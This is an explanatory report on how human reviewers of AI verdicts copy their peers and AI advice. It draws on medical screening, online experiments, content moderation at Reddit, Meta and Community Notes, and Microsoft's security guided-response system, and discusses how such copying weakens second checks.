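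Klompenhouwer's team later asked third readers to decide the disputed Dutch cases retrospectively. With this simulated arbitration, sensitivity was 76% for blind reading and 72.7% for sighted reading, so the advantage of blind reading shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 3.3. The arbitrators had evidently overruled some correct dissents.

### Investment professionals rating one another's ideas

The largest convergence among experts appeared on a website where fund managers and analysts post investment recommendations. Members anonymously rate one another's recommendations from 1 to 5. The website hid the first four ratings of each recommendation and then displayed the average, according to a summary of the research titled *We Follow The Herd When Ratings Are Used*. Botelho (2024), in *From Audience to Evaluator*, used this rule to compare ratings that members gave with and without a visible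 average.

Once the average was visible, new ratings were immediately 54% to 63% closer to it. The early ratings had no detectable relationship with the investments' long-term performance, so later members were converging on a poor guide to quality. A recommendation that happened to receive high early ratings would appear to have broad professional support.

Botelho concludes that members mainly deferred to colleagues whom they assumed to know better. Only specialists resisted, whom the *Online Appendix for From Audience to Evaluator* defines as members who had previously recommended a stock in the same industry. Their resistance fits the theory, in which someone with strong private evidence should trust it over the crowd. A bank could expect similar resistance from an analyst who had investigated many builder scams, but less from a new colleague.

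Members also became about half as likely to rate a recommendation, so some of the convergence may come from people who disagreed and said nothing, rather than people who changed their minds. Reviewers of AI outputs usually can't stay silent, because every item in the queue needs a decision. A reviewer who doesn't want to contradict her colleagues has to confirm the flag, and one who sees no point in adding another opinion can confirm it without looking at the output.

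### Why experts copy only some of the time

Apart from the investors, these experts shifted their verdicts fairly little after seeing their colleagues'. One reason is that they would have agreed on most items anyway. Mammogram readers who hadn't seen the first reader's verdict still agreed with about 70% of recalls and 98% of decisions not to recall. Copying can change the result only in the remaining cases, so a large effect on difficult cases becomes a small effect on average. An average can also hide a rare but serious failure, such as the FBI's mistaken match of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint in 2004, which a later section examines.

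Many of the experts also formed an opinion before they saw anyone else's. The grant reviewers and conference referees had already submitted scores. Most of the pathologists in the study by Kerr and colleagues said that they normally look at the slides before they read the first opinion. A bank reviewer who sees the AI's label, her colleagues' verdicts and the payment all at once has no earlier opinion to defend, so she may copy more than these experts did. The section on safeguards covers whether it helps to make reviewers commit first.

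Screening is probably the closest of these settings to a queue of AI alerts, because readers work quickly through thousands of images and few show cancer. Even copying at the rate estimated in screening, one verdict in six, would noticeably weaken a second check. In the first section's example, each of two reviewers misses 20% of an AI system's errors, and 4% get past both if they work independently. If the second reviewer copied the first at that rate, 6.7% would get past both, an increase of two-thirds.

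## Experiments combining AI advice with peers' judgements

Since 2022, a few experiments have shown people both an AI's verdict and other people's judgements of the same item, whereas the doctors, scientists and investors in the previous section saw no AI verdict. Zhuoran Lu, a computer scientist at Purdue University, led most of these experiments. The participants were online workers doing short tasks for small payments.

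In some of these experiments, but not all, the peers saw the AI's verdict before they judged. Agreement from peers who saw it is weaker evidence, because they may just be repeating it.

### Peers who judged without the AI

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews with the help of an AI that was right about 15 of them. A control group saw only the AI's prediction, while three other groups also saw one other person's judgement of each review. These judgements came from 34 workers who had read the reviews earlier without AI.

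The researchers picked three sets of these workers according to how often they agreed with the AI. The sets also differed in accuracy, as the reported agreement rates imply:

| Peers shown | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Peers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 82% | 60% | 72% |
| Medium agreement | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| Low agreement | 31% | 27% | 42% |

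Seeing a peer's judgement reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong AI advice) in all three groups, but also increased under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Both changes were largest with the low-agreement peers. With the high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.

Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the smaller loss of accuracy when it was right roughly cancelled the larger gain when it was wrong. If these two effects stayed the same size, showing a peer's judgement would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 66% of the time.

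An organisation that employs reviewers to catch AI errors may still want the display. With the AI in this experiment, the display does more good than harm if missing an AI error is at least 1.5 times as bad as overturning a correct verdict. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, missing an error would have to be about ten times as bad.

Lu and colleagues also modelled individual decisions. Their estimates imply that, for a typical participant and review, an objection from a high-agreement peer cut the chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when its prediction was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. A peer's agreement did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI was wrong, participants whose high-agreement peer endorsed its prediction followed it 71% of the time, less often than those who saw no peer's judgement.

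The researchers suggest that participants used the amount of disagreement they saw as a rough guide to the AI's reliability and then trusted it less in general, which would explain why they rejected good advice along with bad. If they had simply copied their peers, seeing peers agree with the AI should have made them more likely to follow it.

These participants had little evidence of their own. The film reviews were almost 300 words long, but people spent only five to eight seconds on each, so most cannot have read them properly. They also had little financial reason to try harder, since copying the AI every time would have earned them 75 cents of the possible $1 bonus. A fraud analyst who has studied a payment should be harder to sway in either direction.

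Confidence did not reliably reflect the quality of the advice. Participants who saw the low-agreement peers were more confident in their correct decisions than the control group was in its own, even though those peers performed worse than chance.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI. The opinions were the same human judgements as before. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and accuracy fell significantly in two. The label made no significant difference, which suggests that people were reacting to the disagreement itself rather than trying to fit in with others.

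### Letting people ask for a second opinion

Second opinions were most harmful when they contradicted a correct AI. In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues therefore showed the peer's judgement only when participants pressed a "Request" button. They hoped people would press it mainly when the AI seemed wrong.

Overall, the groups with the button did no better than the control group. Their under-reliance rose, while their over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly. Most participants never pressed the button; only 31 did in the group with high-agreement peers and 44 in the group with low-agreement peers.

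The researchers then compared these people with control participants similar in age, education and other characteristics. Those who had requested opinions from high-agreement peers followed wrong predictions 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matched controls, and did not reject significantly more right predictions. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the controls, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had requested opinions from low-agreement peers also followed fewer wrong predictions than their controls, but they rejected more right ones.

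It is hard to know whether the opinions caused the improvement. The button was randomly assigned, but participants chose whether to press it. People who ask for a second opinion may be more careful, and would then have caught more AI errors even without one. Matching people on age and education can't remove that difference. The requests were also poorly targeted. In the high-agreement group, people who used the button asked for help on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

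A bank testing such a button should compare all reviewers who have it with all who don't. In this experiment, that comparison showed no benefit.

### Peers who had already seen the AI

At the bank, the colleagues in the peer history would normally have seen the AI's flag before they decided. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, studied a similar arrangement using 40 news stories about COVID-19, half real and half fake. Each participant read a story and judged whether it was real. They then saw a list of earlier participants' final judgements and made their own final judgement, which was added to the list. Some groups saw no AI prediction, some saw one before their first judgement, and others saw one after it.

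People moved towards the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong. When the prediction came before the first judgement, it had a larger effect on people who also saw their peers' judgements than on people who didn't. This is fairly direct evidence that peers who have seen an AI's prediction can amplify its influence.

The 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, which introduced the shared-signal model, reanalysed 480 sequences from this research, each with 11 people. The AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people judging alone were right only about 51.5% of the time. If participants had known these figures and reasoned perfectly, everyone would have followed the AI from the first decision, but they did not:

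| | AI shown before first judgement | AI shown after first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First person in line agreed with the AI | 64% | 65% |
| All 11 people agreed with the AI | 4% | 12% |
| Majority right when the AI was right | 71% | 71% |
| Majority right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 38% |

Groups without an AI reached the right majority verdict about 54% of the time. The figures in the table imply that groups with an AI did so 61% to 63% of the time, so the AI helped overall. But these groups were less accurate than the AI alone, and when the AI was wrong, they did much worse than groups without one.

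The last row of the table depends on only ten stories, because the AI was right about the other 30. Between 12% and 100% of groups sided with the AI, depending on the story.

### How much weight the AI and the peers received

To find out how people combined the evidence, Lu and colleagues fitted this equation to their final judgements:

log-odds of answering "real" = *b* + *w*₁ × AI + *w*₂ × own first judgement + *w*₃ × peers' lead

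The AI's prediction and the person's first judgement each count as +1 for "real" and −1 for "fake". The peers' lead is the number of earlier "real" answers minus the number of "fake" ones. Only the ratios between the weights are meaningful, because their overall size also depends on how erratically people answer.

When the AI's prediction came after the first judgement, it had about half the weight of the person's own impression (estimated ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). The prediction counted as much as a lead of about 3.5 peers, so the person's own impression counted as much as a lead of about seven. Like the participants in the urn experiments, these readers gave their own evidence more weight than other people's.

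If we ignore any general leaning towards "real" or "fake", these ratios imply that the average participant would abandon her own impression once the AI contradicted it and the peers who disagreed with her outnumbered those who agreed by four. In the groups without an AI, the margin would have had to be nine. Peers who have followed the AI themselves can easily produce a margin of four.

The average participant would usually keep her own view when only one peer disagreed, even if the AI's advice matched that peer's judgement. In theory, a second reviewer in this position should defer to an equally accurate first reviewer. The experiment suggests that copying in two-person review may be less common than the theory predicts, at least when the second reviewer has already formed an impression.

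Participants gave the AI's prediction about half the weight of one personal impression, but given the measured accuracies, they should have given it the weight of about 18. The exact number is uncertain because participants' own accuracy was so close to chance. If they had been right 55% of the time, it would have been about five and a half. Nobody knows whether trained reviewers would give the AI more or less weight than these readers did.

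Participants also varied widely around the average. Lu and colleagues sorted them into types by how they weighted the evidence. About 46% relied much more on their own impression than on the AI, and about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The remaining 34% did not clearly belong to either type. In the groups without an AI, no type of participant gave a single peer as much weight as their own impression.

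Even a minority of reviewers who follow the AI can weaken a second check. Suppose a fifth of the bank's reviewers accept every AI verdict and the rest each miss 20% of its errors independently. Two reviewers picked at random would both miss a given AI error 13% of the time, compared with 4% if everyone judged independently.

### Seeing the AI before or after a first judgement

The AI's prediction had as much weight as about 3.5 peers when people saw it after making their first judgement, and 6.1 when they saw it before. Lu and colleagues conclude that an early prediction anchors people more strongly. They could measure the early prediction's weight only relative to the peers' judgements, because it may already have influenced the first judgement.

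The larger ratio could also mean that people paid less attention to their peers. In the fitted model, the AI's weight was nearly the same whether its advice came before the peers' judgements (0.47) or after them (0.42), while the weight on peers was about a third lower when the AI came first. These weights are not strictly comparable between groups, since one group may have answered more erratically than the other.

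Judging first also did little to help groups correct the AI's mistakes. The number of correct majorities differed between the two orders by 2 groups out of 40 when the AI was wrong, and was the same when the AI was right.

### Do people notice that their peers have seen the AI?

People who know that their peers have seen the same AI verdict should treat their peers' agreement with it as weaker evidence. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) had participants judge health news headlines after seeing an AI's prediction, earlier participants' judgements and a verdict supposedly from an expert. Part of the AI's influence reached participants through their peers, whose judgements it had already changed. Participants slightly discounted their peers' opinions when most peers agreed with the AI.

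This discount did not protect them from the AI's mistakes. The AI was always right in the first two experiments. In the third, it was right either 80% or 55% of the time, and participants couldn't tell its right predictions from its wrong ones. The expert's verdict had less influence overall than the AI's prediction. Showing a senior analyst's decision at the bank might therefore not be enough to counteract a wrong flag, although professionals may have more respect for a colleague they know than for a stranger described as an expert.

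### Agreement among several AI advisers

If one AI's mistakes can spread through a group, showing reviewers the verdicts of several AIs might help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 online participants advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They answered, saw each AI's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. Each AI was right exactly 70% of the time.

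Three AIs improved accuracy slightly compared with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, for example, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, and those with one were right 70.6% of the time. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

People responded very differently when one of the three AIs disagreed with the other two. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the answer given by at least two of the AIs.

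| Task | Gave up a right answer: AIs unanimous | Gave up a right answer: one AI dissented | Gave up a wrong answer: AIs unanimous | Gave up a wrong answer: one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

Dissent led people to keep more of their right answers, but also more of their wrong ones. The second-opinion experiments found a similar trade-off. With five AIs, a three-to-two split lowered people's confidence on two of the three tasks, and the advice did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of them.

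Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the AIs agreed. Unanimous verdicts probably came mostly from easier cases, and they were more often right, so people had good reason to follow them. The AIs had also learned from the same 500 examples, so they were more likely to make the same mistakes.

The researchers repeated the three-AI condition with 88 more people, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Together with the labelling experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin, this result suggests that people might respond to a unanimous group of colleagues much as they do to unanimous AIs. But participants knew the advisers were AIs and had no working relationship with them to protect.

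### Regret at going against colleagues

Colleagues can also affect whether people feel safe using an AI at all. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who sees that colleagues or a manager usually consult either an AI or a senior analyst. The employee consults one of the two, and the client complains about the resulting report. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would regret the choice.

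Going against the usual practice added 0.25 points of regret on average, and using the AI added 0.89. The extra regret from using the AI fell from 1.14 points to 0.62 when AI use was normal at the firm. Whether the example came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.

These results support only part of the case for reputational herding. People expected less regret about using the AI when others used it too, which suggests that showing reviewers that their colleagues accepted AI verdicts could make acceptance feel safer. But people who consulted the analyst did not expect significantly more regret when everyone else used the AI. By analogy, a bank reviewer might not feel that overruling an AI is risky just because her colleagues accept its verdicts.

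The analogy is loose because the employee chose whom to consult and did not have to accept or reject a particular verdict. Imagined regret may also differ from what people feel when a real manager is deciding whom to blame. Kornowicz and colleagues report that earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu (2022) found the opposite, that going against the norm caused more regret than using an algorithm. Those experiments involved medical decisions and sports predictions, so the setting may matter a great deal.

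### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolated the effect of peers having seen the AI's advice. The film-review peers had not seen it and the news peers had, but the two tasks also differed in difficulty, in the number of peers shown and in whether people made their own judgement first. Researchers could test the effect by giving three groups of trained reviewers the same alerts and AI verdicts. One group would also see judgements from colleagues who had seen those verdicts, another would see judgements from colleagues who had not, and the third would see no colleagues' judgements.

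Professionals might copy their peers less or more than the participants did, because their training should make them harder to sway but workload and fear of blame could make them readier to copy. Participants also saw judgements of the same item, so we can't infer from these experiments how reviewers would respond to "9 of the last 10 similar alerts confirmed". The closest study to that is still the sales mock-up by Ehsan and colleagues. A disagreement about the same payment gives a reviewer a reason to look at it again, but a list of similar alerts may contain no such disagreement, even if the AI is wrong about the payment in front of her.

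## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Software flags many of the posts they review, and colleagues may already have ruled on the same image or on similar comments. Moderators can therefore face both AI verdicts and their peers' earlier decisions, as the bank's fraud reviewers do. Most of the evidence comes from the platforms' own records, which show how review works in practice but make it hard to identify causes.

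### What moderators can see of earlier decisions

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts. According to its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta disclosed that it keeps banks of images its paid moderators have already judged, and that these banks can "provide guidance" to a moderator who receives a matching image. This guidance could show how peers judged the same item, but the Board did not report whether it includes the earlier verdict, how often moderators see it or whether it changes their decisions. Under one policy, two moderators must agree before an image enters a bank, but the Board did not report whether the second can see the first one's answer.

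In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 volunteer moderators of Reddit communities (subreddits), all but four of whom used Reddit's queue of flagged items. Most said they regularly left the queue to look for context, such as the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions on the item. So some moderators look for their peers' decisions even when the queue doesn't show them. The survey did not measure whether what they find changes their own decisions.

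Newer versions of the queue also show when other moderators are active in it. Reddit added this feature partly to prevent "collisions", Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's term for two moderators unknowingly handling the same item. Collisions waste volunteers' time, but they also give the item a second, independent review.

Copying peers' decisions could change many outcomes on Reddit, because moderators often disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024), which proposes sending disputed items to a panel, cites two studies in which pairs of moderators disagreed about 13% of comments in one and 23% in the other.

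### Predicting what other communities would do

Moderators can also see their peers' past decisions indirectly, through a model's predictions. *Crossmod* (2019) introduced an AI system for Reddit that learned from moderators' past decisions in many communities. The system uses an ensemble of classifiers to predict whether particular communities would remove a comment.

A related paper, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), turns such predictions into a count. It uses 100 classifiers, each trained to predict whether a moderator in one community would remove a given comment, and counts how many predict removal. A moderator who is told that 85 of 100 communities would remove a comment may feel that keeping it goes against 85 groups of colleagues, even though none of them has seen it.

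Crossmod's developers evaluated it by simulating live conversations from two communities with more than 10 million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed a random selection of comments Crossmod had scored. Crossmod was 86% accurate at detecting comments that moderators would remove, and it caught more than 87.5% of them. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online.

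The developers' results suggest that Crossmod can find many violations that existing moderation misses. They also show why a model of past decisions needs careful training data. A comment may still be online because a moderator approved it or because nobody reviewed it, and a model that treats both as approval is trained partly on decisions that moderators never made.

The evaluation measured how well Crossmod predicts moderators' decisions, not how much it influences them. According to a University of Illinois talk announcement, Crossmod was deployed in a community of over 14 million members.

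An accurate count of the communities that would remove a comment can still exaggerate the evidence against it. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) argues that moderation systems must reflect what moderators intend and not just react to superficial features. Suppose 16 of 60 community classifiers have learned to flag any comment that mentions moderators, even a harmless one. A moderator who saw "16 of 60 communities would remove this" might think a sizeable minority had found a real problem, when the 16 classifiers had made the same mistake. Newer systems such as *MoMoE* (2025) add explanations, so a moderator can check more than the number of votes.

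Reddit is introducing Rules Hub, an AI tool that applies rules written by moderators. It can send a post to their queue, hold it back or remove it automatically (Android Authority, 2026). Reddit tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities. When moderators use the tool to fill their queue, they share an AI signal before any of them makes a decision.

### A randomised experiment with votes

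The clearest evidence that visible judgements influence people on a working website comes from an experiment on readers' votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied about 100,000 comments on a social news site where readers can see a comment's current score and vote it up or down. They randomly gave some new comments a fake up-vote and others a fake down-vote, and left the rest alone.

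In an experiment on comment voting, a fake up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no such lasting effect because readers cancelled them out with up-votes. The researchers assigned the fake votes at random, so differences between the comments can't explain these results.

Muchnik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changed opinions, higher turnout and the site's general tendency towards up-votes. Suppose a comment would normally get nine up-votes and three down-votes, for a score of 6. Either kind of fake vote attracts four more voters, who split three to one in the comment's favour, raising the score to 8. The fake vote also persuades one person to switch sides, which moves the score by two points. Leaving out the fake vote itself, the comment ends on 10 after a fake up-vote and on 6 after a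 fake down-vote. Both fake votes changed opinions by the same amount, but the extra voters offset the drop in score from the fake down-vote.

Reviewers of AI outputs have to decide every item in their queue, so extra turnout can't protect them as it did the readers. An unjustified objection might therefore spread more easily among reviewers than a fake down-vote did among readers. Which decisions people copy also varies between settings. The medical grant reviewers lowered generous scores more readily than they raised harsh ones, and the English mammogram readers seemed to copy recalls but not decisions against recall. An organisation would have to test its own reviewers to learn which kind of error they pass on.

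### Rewarding agreement on Community Notes

People may also conform because their organisation rewards agreement. Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers add explanatory notes to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate how helpful each note is, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether the public sees it. In September 2022, the platform began to score raters on whether their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the raters' behaviour changed.

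The algorithm tries to find notes that people with opposing views both consider helpful. It records a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as:

*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *h*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *h*ᵤ is the rater's general generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's broad helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, by the note's slant, *g*ₙ, and is positive when the two match. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and the platform publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.4.

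Suppose *μ* is 0.2, *h*ᵤ is 0, *i*ₙ is 0.3 and *g*ₙ is 0.5. A rater with a viewpoint of 0.8 should give the note about 0.9, and one with a viewpoint of −0.8 should give it about 0.1. The note stays hidden despite its supporters' high ratings because its broad helpfulness is only 0.3.

A contributor's score, called Rating Impact, rises when her rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors needed a score of at least 5 before they could write notes. Social Media Today explains that the score rises for ratings made before a note has a status, so contributors who want to raise it have to predict the final status.

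Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed contributors' viewpoints from the public ratings and compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022. In the table, "minority" means the side of the viewpoint scale with fewer raters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre of the scale | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between viewpoint match (*f*ᵤ × *g*ₙ) and ratings | 0.792 | 0.525 |

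The correlation covers 1,202 people who were active in both periods. The match between a rater's viewpoint and a note's slant strongly predicted her rating before the change, but predicted it much more weakly afterwards.

Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They did not rate significantly fewer notes overall. Like the investment professionals who stopped rating once the average was visible, some contributors may have avoided disagreeing over controversial notes by not rating them.

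### Other explanations for the change

The platform did not assign the new rule at random, so Alimohammadi and colleagues relied mainly on comparing the programme before and after the rule took effect. To check whether the fall in correlation could be due to chance, they shuffled the ratings between the two periods 1,000 times. The shuffled data very rarely showed a fall as large as the real one (*p* = 0.004).

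That test can't rule out the effects of other events in the same months. Twitter showed the notes to all its US users, the US held midterm elections, and Elon Musk bought the company. Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time.

New contributors could have affected the results too, because the algorithm places each rater relative to everyone else. Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore compared people active before October with people who joined between October and January. Among the established contributors, the share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% between the rollout and the period after it. Among the newcomers, it hardly changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. With a 2025 version of the algorithm, the fall among established contributors was 3 percentage points rather than 6.6.

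The timing of the rule makes this comparison harder to interpret. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, Twitter began requiring new contributors to earn writing privileges in September and later extended the requirement to everyone. Weatherbed (2022) reported the extension on 21 December. So for most of the autumn, the contributors whose ratings shifted most did not have to earn the right to write. They may have cared about their scores anyway, or expected the requirement to reach them. The newcomers faced it from the start and may have conformed from their first rating, in which case their ratings would show no later shift.

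A more favourable explanation is that contributors began to judge notes on their merits instead of their politics, as the platform wanted, which would also weaken the correlation between viewpoint and ratings. Unlike the urn experiments, the Community Notes data don't include private judgements, so the ratings can't show whether contributors became fairer or just more cautious.

The algorithm's predictions of the following week's ratings also became worse, with the average squared error rising by 76%. If contributors were all moving towards the same expected outcome, their ratings should have become easier to predict. The larger error could still fit conformity if contributors expected different outcomes, but it could also reflect the other changes on the platform. Conformity is a plausible explanation for the shift, but the data do not establish it.

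### Why this would not be a cascade

Alimohammadi and colleagues model conformity as a compromise between a contributor's private opinion and the outcome she expects:

rating = *ρ* × private opinion + (1 − *ρ*) × expected outcome

The weight *ρ* that a contributor gives her own rating is between 0 and 1. The model assumes that it is no higher for more controversial notes, where people feel more pressure to conform. Suppose a contributor privately rates a note at 0.2 but expects the platform to settle on 0.8. With the same private rating, she reports 0.35 if *ρ* is 0.75 and 0.65 if *ρ* is 0.25.

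In this model, a rater may move towards other raters' views to protect her privileges, even when she is sure they are wrong. In an information cascade, she would follow them because their decisions had convinced her that they were probably right. The model is close to reputational herding, except that an algorithm judges her. She also doesn't need to see anyone's rating of the note, because she can guess the outcome from experience.

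Hiding colleagues' decisions can prevent a cascade, but it would not remove the incentive to agree with them. If the bank hid its peer history but graded analysts on how often they matched the final verdict, an analyst who expected everyone else to confirm a flag would still have a reason to confirm it. A manager might take the resulting agreement as proof that the analysts were reviewing well.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that when contributors conform in this way, the algorithm's estimate of helpfulness remains wrong for at least some notes, however many people rate them. They propose scoring contributors on their consistency instead, which a later section covers. The design of such systems matters beyond X. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), the company initially built its own version with X's open-source algorithm, which uses each contributor's rating history.

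### One mistaken decision, copied automatically

Software can also spread a wrong decision without any reviewer copying another. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest, in which three officers appear to beat a person lying on the ground. Meta removed it in January 2022 because it matched an entry in one of the company's image banks.

Meta's image banks store each image as a hash, a string of data that software can compare with other posts. A bank can delete matching posts, put a warning on them or leave them alone. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, so Meta's software removed every copy it found.

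The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal, this time because it judged that the cartoon broke its rules on violence and incitement. After the Oversight Board chose the case, Meta accepted that both decisions were wrong and restored the post about a month after removing it.

By then, 215 users had appealed against removals of the cartoon, and reviewers had sided with 210 of them (98%), whereas reviewers who herded would have upheld the earlier decision. But their verdicts did not remove the cartoon from the bank, so the original mistake stayed in force. The number of successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time the user's post was removed. A month later, when the Board raised the case, the company still had not reviewed the cartoon's entry.

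A bank concentrates mistakes, even if it doesn't increase their average number. Suppose people post 1,000 copies of a harmless image and each reviewer has a 2% chance of judging it harmful, close to the share of appeals that failed in this case. If a different person independently reviews each copy, Meta wrongly removes about 20. If one person's decision applies to every copy through the bank, there is a 98% chance that Meta removes none and a 2% chance that it removes all 1,000. The average is still 20, but if that person is wrong, no copy gets a different verdict that might reveal the mistake.

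Requiring two independent reviewers to agree would cut the chance of that mistake to 0.04%. Meta told the Board that banks under this policy already had a two-person rule. If Meta followed that rule in this case, two people made the same error, either independently or because one influenced the other.

The removals also leave a misleading record, because a thousand deletions of the cartoon would look like strong evidence against it even though they came from a single entry. If Meta's banks show reviewers what happened to matching images, a wrong entry could mislead reviewers too, since they might take its removals for their peers' decisions.

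According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a bank entry for another review after a few successful appeals, provided they make up a reasonable share of the total. For some established banks, teams pull out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in wrongful removals. When reviewers decide that an image is harmless, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies.

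The circuit breaker addresses the main failure in the Colombian case, where removals continued after an alert went off. But Meta did not adopt a single deadline for correcting all its banks, and it declined to publish the banks' error rates for each content policy, arguing that the figures would not give a full picture. Without those rates, outsiders can't easily tell how well the changes have worked.

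The new safeguards also depend heavily on user appeals. People have a reason to appeal when Meta removes a harmless post, but the person who posted a harmful image won't complain if an "ignore" bank wrongly protects it. Meta would need user reports or its own checks to find these mistakes.

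## Evidence from security operations

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that sorts and responds to an organisation's security alerts, work much like the bank's fraud reviewers. Software flags suspicious activity, an AI system may recommend a verdict, and analysts may be able to reach colleagues' verdicts on similar cases from the same screen. Vendors have described in some detail how their products choose what to show, but there is far less evidence about how analysts respond to what they see.

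### Alerts, incidents and verdicts

An alert is a warning about a possible threat, such as a login from an unusual country. It comes from a detector, which is either a rule or a machine-learning model. Software groups alerts that share evidence, such as a file or user account, into an incident.

Analysts then give the incident one of three verdicts. A true positive is a real attack, and a false positive is a false alarm. A benign positive is real but harmless activity, as when a company's own testers try to break into its network.

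Analysts don't all use the third category, benign positive, in the same way. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) tested a model that predicts analysts' verdicts. In the region the paper examined most closely, 81% of the model's mistakes were confusions between benign positives and one of the other two verdicts, mainly because SOCs have no standard definition of a benign positive. Colleagues' verdicts can teach an analyst how her team uses the category, but they are a weaker guide to whether a particular login is an attack.

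### How past verdicts become recommendations

The model is part of guided response, a system Microsoft launched in April 2024 in its Defender security product. The system recommends verdicts, finds similar past incidents and suggests actions such as isolating a computer.

Microsoft trains the model every week on incidents that customers' analysts have judged. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Its inputs include the detectors that fired, the severity of the alerts and the organisation that received them, so it can learn the habits of a particular SOC. Microsoft leaves out incidents that nobody judged, which avoids the problem in the Reddit data, where an unreviewed comment could look like an approved one.

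The system processes new incidents every 15 minutes. It shows a recommended verdict only when the model is confident enough that 90% of such recommendations should be right. This happens for 41% of incidents. It also lists up to five similar incidents from the same organisation's previous 180 days. It finds at least one for 98% of incidents, so analysts can see earlier cases far more often than recommended verdicts.

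### Why the similar incidents tend to agree with the model

The search starts with past incidents that set off the same detectors and have the same "triage recommendation" as the new one. If there are fewer than five, the system adds incidents with the same detectors but a different recommendation. If there are still too few, it looks for incidents that share other features.

Suppose the same set of detectors fired in 100 past incidents, and analysts judged 90 to be false positives and 10 to be real attacks. To save space, the system stores at most five incidents per verdict for each set of detectors, so it keeps five false positives and five real attacks. The analyst sees the five that match the model's recommendation. If the model recommends "true positive", she sees five real attacks, even though 90% of the past incidents were false positives.

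The analyst sees five earlier cases that seem to support the model, but the search would have returned matching cases whatever the model recommended, so the match is not evidence about the new incident. It may still influence her. In the experiment with three AI advisers, people were much less likely to give up a right answer when one adviser dissented, and this search rule tends to leave out dissenting cases.

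The example assumes that the system matches the model's recommendation to the verdicts analysts gave. Freitas and Gharib use "recommendation" and "grade" loosely, so they may instead mean that the system compares the model's new recommendation with its old ones. In that case, the list could include incidents where analysts had overruled the model, which would be more useful to a sceptical reviewer. It could also include incidents no analyst judged, because the system stores those too.

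An exact match means only that the same detectors fired. The users, files and circumstances may all differ, so an analyst has to open the earlier incidents to check whether their verdicts apply to the current one.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Across 12 regions, the model's precision averaged 87% and its recall 86%. Freitas and Gharib averaged both figures over the three verdicts. For the "true positive" verdict, for example, precision is the share of those verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of all true positives that the model found. The 41% coverage figure comes from the stricter setting, in which the system shows only recommendations that should be right 90% of the time.

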